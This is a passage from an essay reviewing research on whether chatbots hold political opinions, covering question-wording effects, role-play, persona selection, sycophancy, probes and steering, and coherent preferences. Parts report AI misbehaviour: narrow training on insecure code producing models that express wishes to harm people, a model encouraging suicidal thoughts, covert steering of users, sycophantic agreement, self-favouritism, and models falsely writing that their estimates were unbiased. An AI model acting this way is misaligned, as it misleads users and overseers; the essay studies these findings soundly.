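Early tests of chatbots' politics often used the Political Compass Test, the 62-proposition questionnaire that Gurgurov and colleagues also used. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) checked how much the results depend on how the questions are worded. They made GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B choose among the test's four answers and changed only the question in front of each proposition, asking for the model's "view" in one version, for example, and its "thoughts" in another. They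 set the temperature to zero, so random sampling could not explain the differences in their answers.

GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its thoughts, but disagreed when asked for its view. Across ten wordings of the question, it contradicted itself on 23 of a political test's 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Rewording the question could move either model further on the test's political map than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

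Both models still came out on the economic left and the libertarian side in every version, even though many of their individual answers changed with the wording. Someone who accepts a claim when asked for their "thoughts" but rejects it when asked for their "view" has hardly formed an opinion on it. These reversals are easier to explain if the outputs reflect the society behind the training data, because we would then expect answers to shift with the wording.

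Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes a simpler check from April 2023. The testers gave ChatGPT a statement in one conversation and its opposite in another, and allowed only "Support" or "Not support" as answers. ChatGPT supported the statement that access to abortion should be a woman's right and rejected the opposite. It was just as consistent about higher taxes on people with high incomes. But it rejected both the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy and the statement that it would be bad policy.

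Brookings concludes that chatbots lack core beliefs, but this test can't establish that. The instructions told ChatGPT to consider only facts and to say whether they supported each statement. Someone who thinks facts alone can't settle the value of a basic income could say, without contradiction, that the facts support neither claim.

Newer models seem steadier, though not uniformly. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models rarely changed sides across three phrasings of questions on 24 issues, and that GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the same side on every issue. But on some issues, as many as five models changed sides. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), models' answers to the original Political Compass propositions correlated at 0.79 to 0.97 with their answers to paraphrases, but their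 overall political placement still changed with the wording. This can happen because a correlation is unaffected by a small shift in the same direction on every question, and many small shifts add up.

Size alone doesn't seem to make a model's views more consistent. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compares larger and smaller models from four families and finds that consistency improved with size only for DeepSeek.

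### Answer formats, political labels and existing policies

Even the layout of a question can change a chatbot's answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

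This result gives little support to any reading, because the order of the options is neither a reason to change one's mind nor an attitude that a model could have picked up from a society. It is mainly a reason to be cautious about the tests, including those that match a model with a country. For instance, when Tao and colleagues found GPT-4o closest to Finland, part of the match may have come from the test's format.

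Khan and colleagues also had the models choose between cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express different cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Some preferences shifted when the models had to explain their reasoning before giving a rating. Others shifted when the instructions called the model a career coach instead of a hiring manager, although the researchers had picked roles in which people should agree on what makes a good letter.

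Political labels are a more realistic test, because people on different sides of a dispute use different words. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and put them to ten models. The questions covered ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. On average, answers to the paired questions differed by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and each label shifted answers towards the side that uses it.

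Changing the label reversed the model's side in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models. The closed models were therefore fairly consistent, as they should be if chatbots express their own opinions, but a model that mostly answers near the middle of the scale has little opportunity to change sides.

Loaded premises had a larger effect, 1.14 points. One question about immigration, for example, first mentioned either pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth. Such a premise offers a reason, so anyone with an open mind would probably shift somewhat. In the multiple-choice version, the figure also includes agreement with the premise itself, so it probably overstates how much the models' policy views changed.

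A chatbot's view can depend even more on whether a policy already exists. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested six chatbots on trade-offs between climate policy and other goals. In one example, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause, but if the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

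Across 28,800 answers, the chatbots advised going ahead with a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% when it was new. Treating the two differently can be reasonable, because repealing a policy has costs and people may have come to rely on it. Still, the chatbot in the turbine example has a preference for leaving things as they are, and not much of a view about turbines and birds. If the pattern extends to student debt, a chatbot might advise one government not to cancel debts and another not to reverse a cancellation.

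Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, so a deliberate choice by one company is an unlikely cause. People also tend to demand better arguments for change than for keeping things as they are, so the influence of society through the training data would naturally explain the chatbots' caution. Similar post-training at several companies could also produce it.

### Role-play

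If a chatbot is playing a character, a change of role should change the view it expresses. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as a program that continues a script. The script begins with a hidden passage that introduces a helpful assistant. The user's messages follow, and the model writes what such an assistant would plausibly say. Each new message adds to the description of the role, so a user can shift the model into a different role without meaning to.

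An actor usually knows the part in advance, whereas the model has only a range of parts that fit the text so far. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with twenty questions, in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object but does not choose one at the start. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and eventually names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

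A chatbot that says it opposes cancelling student debt may likewise have had no view until it produced the sentence. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no true voice hidden behind its characters, and that "it is role-play all the way down". They were writing mainly about base models, and they noted that a chatbot playing twenty questions could commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue. Current chatbots that reason in writing before they reply can settle on a side in the same way, but those notes usually don't carry over to the next conversation.

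### How post-training selects a character

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues describes how post-training changes a base model that can already simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. On this account, each example answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that question, including in ways that the example doesn't show.

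In its simplest form, the process resembles updating on evidence:

new odds of character A over B = old odds × (chance that A would give the answer ÷ chance that B would)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the Assistant is at first equally likely to be a cautious economist or a campaigner. The developer then rewards a sober answer about household budgets, which the economist would be four times as likely to give. The chance that the Assistant is the economist rises from 50% to 80%. If 80% of these economists and 20% of these campaigners oppose cancelling student debt, the chance that the Assistant opposes it rises from 50% to 68%, although no training example was about student debt. Marks and colleagues think that real post-training works somewhat like this, but that the strict version is too simple.

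Their best evidence comes from training that had surprising side effects. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people. That makes sense if the training teaches a model to act like the kind of programmer who would hide security holes in a customer's software. The effect disappears when the requests openly ask for insecure code. In another experiment, training on archaic bird names led a model to say that the United States has 38 states, as though the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

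Researchers also looked inside a version of GPT-4o that had become malicious after narrow training of this kind. They found a pattern of internal activity, and the same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening the pattern made the bad behaviour more common, and weakening it had the opposite effect. GPT-4o had apparently learned this type of character during pretraining, and the later training brought it out.

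None of these experiments concerned political opinions. Marks and colleagues also warn that researchers may recognise patterns inherited from pretraining more easily than patterns created by post-training, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. But if political opinions work the same way, a developer could change a chatbot's answer on student debt just by rewarding a certain tone of voice.

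Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried adding a new character to the pretraining text. They had another model write short first-person moral reflections based on a list of principles, and inserted these into about 10% of the documents. By their definition, someone who is formal at work and casual with friends has a single persona as long as their values are consistent.

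Models trained on these reflections from the start gave truthfulness and justice the highest priority in moral dilemmas. Models that had the same post-training, but saw the reflections only late in pretraining or never, put learning and creativity first. Ceron and colleagues found correlations between web text and policy stances, but this was an experiment, so it is good evidence that pretraining text can cause an assistant's values. The models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the dilemmas were about ethics, not policy.

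The experiment doesn't favour a single reading. The values came through the pretraining text, which fits the reflection reading, but the developers had put those values in the text. The benefits also shrank when post-training did not connect the Assistant to the new persona, as expected under the character reading.

### Aims beyond the Assistant

Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything in a chatbot besides the Assistant has aims. On one view, the network is like a shoggoth, an alien monster from horror fiction, and wears the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. A human-like character could also be playing the Assistant, faithfully or not.

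A less dramatic possibility is that the network contains a router, a simple mechanism that selects which character responds. If a company rewarded long conversations, the router might give each user whichever character keeps that user talking, even if no character has that aim. One user could then meet an opponent of debt cancellation and another a supporter, without either character lying. If the network is like an operating system that only runs the characters, the opinion can belong only to the Assistant, but if it is a "shoggoth" with goals of its own, the Assistant's opinion may be only a means to those goals.

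An experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the purest version of the operating-system view. They wrote a user message that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless maths problem if a coin landed heads and asked for help with mass poisoning if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. When the model continued the user's text, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each result about 50% of the time.

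The Assistant's preferences affected words that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The network itself may have acquired these preferences, or it may have learned to expect events to turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues do not think the evidence settles which explanation is right. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a study of whether models recognise their own writing, holds that if a model has a self, that self is the Assistant.

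### How firmly a model stays in character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how close models stay to their default character. They had three open models answer questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged the internal activity for each role. Since this activity is a list of numbers, one can subtract one average from another:

Assistant axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity in the other roles

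A reply's position along this axis measures how much the model is acting as the Assistant. In all three models, the axis closely resembled the main direction in which the roles differed. Reviewers and consultants were near the Assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were towards the other. The roles differed in nearly the same ways in the one base model the researchers could check, so pretraining had probably already created the range of characters that includes the Assistant.

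Coding and practical questions kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis. Conversations with distressed users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move them away from it. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the models' internal activity within its normal range along the axis made harmful replies less common. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

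They did not test the character reading's prediction that a model's opinions change as it drifts away from the Assistant. A researcher could test this by asking the model about student debt at the start of a conversation that causes drift and again after the drift.

Users and businesses can also assign a chatbot a persona. Early studies found that chatbots given the persona of a particular group also expressed that group's prejudices. According to Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Simmons showed in 2023 that models given a liberal or conservative identity produced moral justifications with the biases associated with that identity.

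Models can be poor at imitating people. When Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from particular countries, the average distance between the models' answers and people's answers was about six times the average distance between the answers of people from different countries. With optimised instructions, it was still almost twice as large. On average, another country's survey answers would have been a better guide to a country's opinions than a model playing one of its citizens.

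An assigned persona also leaves some of a model's behaviour unchanged. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona and had other models score their comments on political dilemmas from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The persona clearly moved a model's starting position but had little effect on how far the model then moved towards the user. If personas with different politics give way to a similar degree, the tendency to give way probably belongs to something they share. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) also finds that a model's personas share some internal information about preferences.

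Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran the same personas on different models to separate the model's influence from the persona's. The personas came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and posted and commented in a simulated network. When four models shared the network, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts attracted, and the persona explained 5.6%. A classifier could identify the model from word choice 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time.

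So a model changes the characters it plays. But popularity and vocabulary are different from opinions, and a model might give two characters the same style and different views on student debt. Each persona also consisted of only a name, a short biography and up to five old posts, and a fuller description might have had more influence.

### Agreeing with the user

A view that changes to match the user's is the hardest to attribute to the chatbot itself. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) turned 333 tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism into plain statements of opinion and gave them to five models. On average, the models agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. The ratio was 1.6 for ChatGPT, which often replied that it had no opinion, and 6.2 for a small Llama model.

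Nehring and colleagues attribute this agreement to the training text, in which a document that starts out against abortion usually continues against it. GPT-3, which was not designed for chat, also agreed 2.9 times as often as it disagreed. This fits their explanation and supports the view that chatbot outputs reflect the society behind the training data. But the models agreed with 34% of the statements in favour of these causes and only 15% of those against, so both the user's view and the model's own lean affected the answers.

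Post-training can add to the problem. In work cited by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Perez and colleagues (2023) found evidence that training on human feedback can make models more likely to give the answer a user prefers. This supports the weaker form of the developer reading, because raters may prefer answers that match their own views.

Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, tested whether it is enough for a user to state a belief. They told six models, for example, "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified", or the opposite, and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. A model that ignored the user's belief would side with the user half the time. If a model always picks a side, the difference between its answers to users with opposite beliefs is

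difference = 2 × (share of answers that side with the user − 50%)

Qwen 2.5, the most agreeable of the six models, sided with the user 56.5% of the time, a difference of 13 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 51.5% of the time, a difference of about 3 points that could easily be chance. By this measure, a user's belief has only a modest influence on recent models.

The models' answers shifted much more when users asked for evidence that supported or challenged their own view. The share of answers that matched the request ranged from 59% for Claude to 84% for Gemini 3 Pro. On opinions, this need not mean much, since asking for one side of a case is asking for advocacy. But it also happened with facts, and some models justified the claim that the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees by bringing in curved surfaces.

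Other tests find a clearer influence when users describe themselves. In experiments by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, every model with enough data shifted in a liberal direction for users who said they were liberal and in a conservative direction for those who said they were conservative. Stated ideology mattered more than race, gender, age or education. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a similar result by Törnberg and Schimmel, in which models showed less liberal bias when the user was conservative. These findings are compatible with the small effects that Adas and colleagues measured, because a model can move half a point on a five-point scale and still give the same yes-or-no answer.

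Fu and colleagues compared how 13 models responded to a user's stated opinion and to a description of the user's political type. Models that adjusted their answers to one did not necessarily adjust them to the other. When a user supplied both, the combined effect was generally smaller than the sum of the two. This counts somewhat against the suggestion, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, that a single goal of pleasing the user explains why a chatbot's answers vary. A model with that goal should presumably use every clue about what the user wants to hear.

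Models may also respond differently to an opinion when they are replying to the person who holds it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first assessed people's opinions and conduct independently, then shifted towards agreement or avoided taking a side when replying to the people themselves. A person who did this would have a view but be too polite to state it, so the result fits the opinion and character readings better than most evidence of sycophancy does. But the independent assessment is also an answer to a prompt, and it isn't obvious why it should count as the sincere one.

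### People's answers also shift

People's survey answers also change with the wording of the question, so if such changes showed that chatbots have no opinions, they might show the same about people. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argues that most people answer survey questions based on whichever considerations come to mind, rather than having an opinion already formed on each one. Some of these considerations conflict, and the wording of a question affects which ones people think of. Americans, for example, are much more willing to spend more on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare".

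Suppose someone has ten considerations about student debt, seven against cancellation and three for it, and answers according to the majority of the three that come to mind. If all ten are equally likely to come up, this person will oppose cancellation about 82% of the time. Now suppose the question mentions freeing a generation from debt, which always brings one of the favourable considerations to mind. The person will then oppose cancellation only if the other two are both unfavourable, so the figure falls to 58%, even though the person has learned nothing and has not changed their mind.

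Voters' answers also shift with the way a question is put, much as a chatbot's do. Shifts of the size that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found when they changed political labels therefore can't rule out that chatbots express opinions of their own, because by that standard most voters would have no opinions either. Adas and colleagues cite a study by Lior and colleagues in which framing influenced models in much the same way as it influenced people.

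In some tests, however, chatbots do worse than people. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models were more likely than humans to favour doing nothing in moral dilemmas. They also leaned towards "no", even when the question was reworded so that the same position required a "yes". Zaller's account explains why a loaded phrase changes an answer, because the phrase brings a consideration to mind. It doesn't explain as well why GPT-3.5 answered differently when asked about its "thoughts" and its "view", since neither word brings up anything about sex or marriage.

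Someone with an opinion may not give the same answer every time, but the side they take depends mainly on the issue. Their view usually survives changes that give no reason to reconsider, such as a new word for "opinion", a reversed list of options or a user who hopes for a "yes", whereas a new argument does give a reason. Changed answers during role-play should count least against the Assistant having an opinion, because an actor who plays a campaigner for an evening keeps his own politics. It matters more whether the Assistant's view returns when the role ends.

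The standard has to apply issue by issue. In 2023, ChatGPT met part of it on abortion and taxes, where it kept its side when testers reversed the statement. GPT-3.5 failed it on more than a third of the Political Compass propositions, even though its general lean was stable. Meeting the standard is not enough to show that a chatbot has an opinion, since a recorded message would also give the same answer however the question was worded.

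In the invented example, the chatbot answers "no" 71% of the time when asked about cancelling student debt. If that figure stays near 71% for every neutral wording and for users on both sides, the chatbot is about as consistent as a person who is torn but leans against cancellation. If it is 95% for one wording and 40% for another, the 71% is only an average over the ways people ask.

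## Do chatbots hold positions that their answers do not state?

If a chatbot only lays out both sides of the student-debt question, researchers have no stated view to check for consistency. The chatbot might still lean toward one side in a way that affects which arguments it questions and what it recommends. To find such a lean, researchers have to make the chatbot pick a side in one conversation and then look for traces of that side in others.

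### Asking for a side, then for advice

Pradhan and colleagues did this in November 2026 with six models and 220 contested questions. There were 50 questions each on public policy, moral dilemmas, everyday etiquette and software engineering, and 20 on how far people should rely on AI. Three of the models were commercial (GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5) and three were open-weight (Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B).

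To find each model's side, the researchers first made it choose between the two. They then raised the same question in new conversations, using three kinds of prompt. In the advocacy prompt, the user asks for the best first-person argument for one side. In the hypothetical prompt, the user has been asked the question, leans towards one side and wants help thinking it through. In the advice prompt, the user also leans towards one side but has to make the decision, such as whether to stand up as soon as a plane has landed. Each prompt came in two versions, one for each side.

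The researchers changed the signs of the judge models' scores, which run from −4 to +4, so that a positive score always meant support for the side the model had picked. If s₁ is the score when the user leans towards that side and s₂ the score when the user leans against it, then

own influence = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ 2

ask influence = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ 2

Suppose a model picks "no" on cancelling student debt. Its reply scores +3 when the user also leans towards "no", and −1, which is slight support for cancellation, when the user leans towards "yes". Own influence is then 1 and ask influence is 2, so the user's lean affected the reply twice as much as the model's own side did. These values would be 0 and 4 for a model that always fully backed the user, and 4 and 0 for one that always fully backed its own side.

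A forced choice may create the position it is supposed to measure. Using separate conversations partly addresses this problem, because a side that the model chose only to satisfy one prompt should not predict what it tells a different user later. The six forced choices also split evenly in only 13 of 1,320 combinations of model and question, whereas models that split 71–29, like the chatbot in the example, would have produced about 230 ties.

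### How the models differed

All six models argued at nearly full strength for whichever side the user requested. Ask influence averaged 3.87 in the advocacy prompts, and own influence was close to zero. The models differed much more from one another when the user wanted help thinking. The table gives their results for the hypothetical prompts on public policy.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Strength of forced choice (0 to 4) | Replies with no verdict |
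|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported whatever the user leaned towards, while Sonnet and Muse usually reached no verdict. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user. Adding and subtracting Grok's two figures gives an average score of +2.93 for users who agree with it and +0.11 for users who disagree. Since Grok almost always reached a verdict, the second average probably mixes replies that support the user with replies that contradict them.

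On student debt, Grok contradicted users whichever way they leaned. All six of its replies opened with "No.", and the two that Pradhan and colleagues quote both scored +4. Sonnet began by offering to "pressure-test this view rather than just reinforce it", and then gave the strongest case for whichever side the user favoured.

Sonnet and Muse give similar replies, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. Pradhan and colleagues infer that Muse's replies conceal strong views and Sonnet's conceal weak ones. On public policy, though, Muse's own influence was too small to distinguish from zero. If a position appears only when a model is forced to choose and does not affect its advice, the prompt may well have created that position.

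The models' own sides had little influence on policy replies, except in Grok's case. They had much more influence in moral dilemmas, such as whether to report systematic fraud despite a confidentiality agreement. Pradhan and colleagues say this influence was more than four times as strong in moral dilemmas for every model. That can't be right for Grok, at least on the hypothetical prompts, because its policy score there was 1.52, and four times that is more than the scale allows. But the order of the subjects by this influence was stable across models. When the user personally had to decide, the models gave less weight to the user's leaning and about the same weight to their own side.

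All six models had the same one-line system prompt and all could argue either side, so neither instructions nor ability explains these differences. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that training determines how far a model's position affects its advice, whether or not the developer intended it. This conclusion supports the weaker form of the developer reading, although a comparison of finished models can't separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining.

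### Criticism without a stated view

The side a model picked in one conversation predicted which users it would criticise in another. In the hypothetical conversations, the models one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46% of the time when the user leaned against the side the model had picked, and 16% of the time when the user leaned towards it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never presented a view as its own. Sonnet presented a view as its own in 42% of its critical replies, Grok in 1% and Muse in none.

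Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, but "covert" is too strong for some of the 85%. A reply that opens "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale" counts as undisclosed because it states the verdict as fact rather than opinion. The user can see which side the chatbot takes, but not that another chatbot might have answered differently.

The classifiers also found a disclosed view in 99% of the advocacy replies, even though the prompt had told the model to write in the first person and half the replies defended the side it had not picked. The classifiers evidently respond to the grammatical form of an opinion, so their label is a poor measure of how candid a model is.

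Some chatbot replies influence users without making that influence apparent. Pradhan and colleagues asked Sonnet whether a small team should regularly use pair programming, in which two people write code together. Sonnet's own position was against a blanket rule. It warned the user who wanted the rule that the research was more mixed than advocates usually admit, and told the user who preferred solo work that theirs was "a solid case". Both replies supported Sonnet's position, and neither user would know what it had told the other.

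In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar influence when users had not asked for an opinion. On practical questions with answers that are hard to check, the information models gave was affected by their values, including a preference for morally good outcomes and for the company that had developed the model. On a task that required rough numerical estimates, Claude models falsely wrote in their reasoning that their answers were unbiased, while Qwen models explained how their values biased the result. We would expect a held position to affect answers even when nobody asks about it, so a value that biases an estimate is more like a held position than an opinion given on request is.

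### Probes and steering

Pradhan and colleagues could examine the internal activity of only the three open-weight models. They trained linear probes to predict whether a user's request matched the side the model had picked, using the model's internal activity after it had read the request. On public policy, the probe for Ministral was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%. Ministral's advice on these questions followed the user's lean very closely, so its internal activity contained information about this match that its replies barely showed.

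The researchers measured this accuracy on questions they had not used to train the probe, so it could not have memorised Ministral's side on each one. Probes trained on one kind of prompt also worked on the others. Even when a model was writing as a sincere supporter of one side, a probe could detect whether the model had picked that side when forced to choose. One would expect the same of an actor who has political views and is playing someone with different ones.

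Still, the probe measures whether the model agrees with a given statement, and that agreement might reflect something simpler than a position on student debt. The favoured statements may, for instance, sound more moderate or resemble what the Assistant usually endorses. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly track a general direction for the Assistant persona. Questions on which two models pick opposite sides would provide a better test, because a statement's tone is the same for both models and a probe that relied on tone would get one of them wrong.

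To test whether the signal affects the advice, the researchers subtracted a model's average activity when it disagreed with a request from its average when it agreed. They then pushed the model's activity along the resulting direction, always against the model's own side. Qwen's average score in the hypothetical conversations went from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's advice also reversed, while Muse's barely changed. An equally strong push in a random direction had almost no effect.

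When prompts asked them to argue a given side, all three models still did so at nearly full strength under the same push, so it didn't simply make them replace "yes" with "no" everywhere. The signal seems to affect what a model recommends when the choice is open, which is where a position should matter.

However, the steering was very strong. The full push was three times the natural gap between agreement and disagreement, and it garbled about half of Ministral's replies, which the researchers excluded. A push half as strong moved Ministral in the same direction and kept 96% of its replies fluent, but it was still 1.5 times the natural gap. When the researchers deleted the direction, the advice did not change. They suggest that the network stores the same information in several places. This is plausible, but pushing along the direction may also override the advice even if the direction does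 not normally produce it.

Even so, these experiments come closer to supporting the opinion reading than any test of consistency does. Information about a model's side was present whether or not the reply stated it, and in two of three models, changing the related activity could reverse the advice. The same evidence can also support the character reading, because the models were acting as the Assistant when they made the forced choices that defined their side.

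### Do the preferences fit together?

Someone's opinions usually have some connection to each other. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such connections in 23 models by making them choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. From the choices, the researchers estimated how much each model valued each outcome:

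probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average value of an outcome, σ² is the variance of that value from one choice to the next, and Φ converts the gap between two averages into a probability using the normal curve. Suppose a model's average value for "governments reject debt cancellation" is 0.55 higher than for "governments cancel student debt", and the two variances sum to 1. The model will then choose rejection about 71% of the time.

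The largest models rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that would make their preferences hard to place on a single scale of values. Such cycles appeared in less than 1% of triples, compared with the quarter that random choices would produce. Linear probes could predict the estimated values from the models' internal activity. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models gave the answer with the highest estimated value more than 60% of the time.

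Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems and do not merely repeat biases in their training text. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But different models' values became more alike as the models became more capable, which the researchers think is probably due to overlapping pretraining data. If so, coherent values can come from society's writing, and their coherence alone does not favour the view that chatbots express their own opinions over the view that they reflect society.

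In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test by writing three better and three worse versions of each of 100 outcomes from the earlier study. A model should choose a better version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. On average, only 59.5% of the sequences of seven versions met this condition throughout. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, so consistency did not always increase with size. All three sizes of GPT-5.4 did better when they could reason before answering.

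The models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, and most consistent about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing contradictions in their training text, since people disagree more about religious questions than about whether saving lives is good. Random error would have affected all subjects about equally. The view that chatbots reflect the society behind their training data explains this pattern better than the view that they express their own opinions.

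The 59.5% figure is not a good estimate of how many preferences are coherent, though. If a model picked an outcome in ten of 20 trials and a slightly better version in nine, the whole sequence failed, even if the trend was generally upward. A model that ignored every improvement and gave the same answer at all seven steps would have passed.

None of these choices had consequences for the models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models perform the tasks they chose and still found stable preferences, including an aversion to tedious work. Unlike Ajayi and colleagues, they found that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

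Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who could not see which outcome was at stake preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to do its best, its work won 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve.

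This is fairly good evidence that the rankings don't work as goals. It is weaker evidence on whether they are opinions, since an economist who opposes cancelling student debt might not write a better translation if the sponsor promised to lobby against cancellation.

### Preference for itself and for AI-written text

A chatbot's view of a technology company is a special case because the company may be its maker. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models attach one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, to each word in a list of good and bad words. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o's choices favoured GPT over Claude 90% of the time and over Gemini 98% of the time. When the researchers used the model through OpenAI's interface for software developers, the figures fell to 51% and 53%, and the preference disappeared.

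The likely reason is that the website's system prompt identifies the model as ChatGPT. When the researchers added such a line, the figures returned to 91% and 94%. When they told GPT-4o that it was Claude or Gemini, it favoured GPT less than 1% of the time. It favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time when told it was ChatGPT and 10% of the time when told it was Gemini. It also rated a job applicant slightly higher if the applicant had praised the model that GPT-4o had been told it was.

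One line of instructions can reverse this preference, so it is hardly GPT-4o's settled view of OpenAI. The model did consistently tend to regard whatever counts as "me" as good, a tendency that is very common in human writing. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their own group. Base models have had no post-training, so this favouritism very probably came from their pretraining text. The reflection reading then explains why models show this favouritism, and the character reading explains why it shifts with the name a model is assigned.

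Lehr and colleagues argue that role-play does not explain the preference, because the preference hardly weakened when they told the models to be neutral and unbiased. This test is weak, since people who sincerely try to be impartial still tend to favour their own group, and a model playing a human-like character would do the same.

Models also seem to favour AI-written text. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), five models saw two descriptions of each item, one by a person and one by a model, and chose between them. When GPT-4 wrote the AI description, the models picked the product with that description 89% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. The gap was smaller for scientific papers (78% and 61%) and films (70% and 58%). There were only 13 human judges, so the human figures are rough.

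Nobody told the models who had written each description, so what looks like solidarity among machines may not depend on recognising AI authorship, as Yu (2025) points out in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. In a reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) checked whether models especially liked their own writing. They chose it only 1.9 percentage points more often than the text's general appeal and each model's general habits would predict. This difference could easily be chance, and the data would very probably have revealed a difference of five points.

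The models seem to prefer the same kind of prose. Similar post-training could explain this, because raters reward a certain style and the models learn both to write it and to prefer it. If a user asks a chatbot to compare a human-written article on student debt with an AI-written one, it might recommend the AI-written one, whichever side that article takes.

### Beliefs that the training text does not state

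Developers could also give a chatbot a position without writing it down. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, based an experiment on Beck's cognitive model, a theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, a core belief such as "I am incapable" affects what people notice, how they explain events and whether they try. The researchers trained ten open-weight models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. All the reactions were written from one such belief, but hardly any named it.

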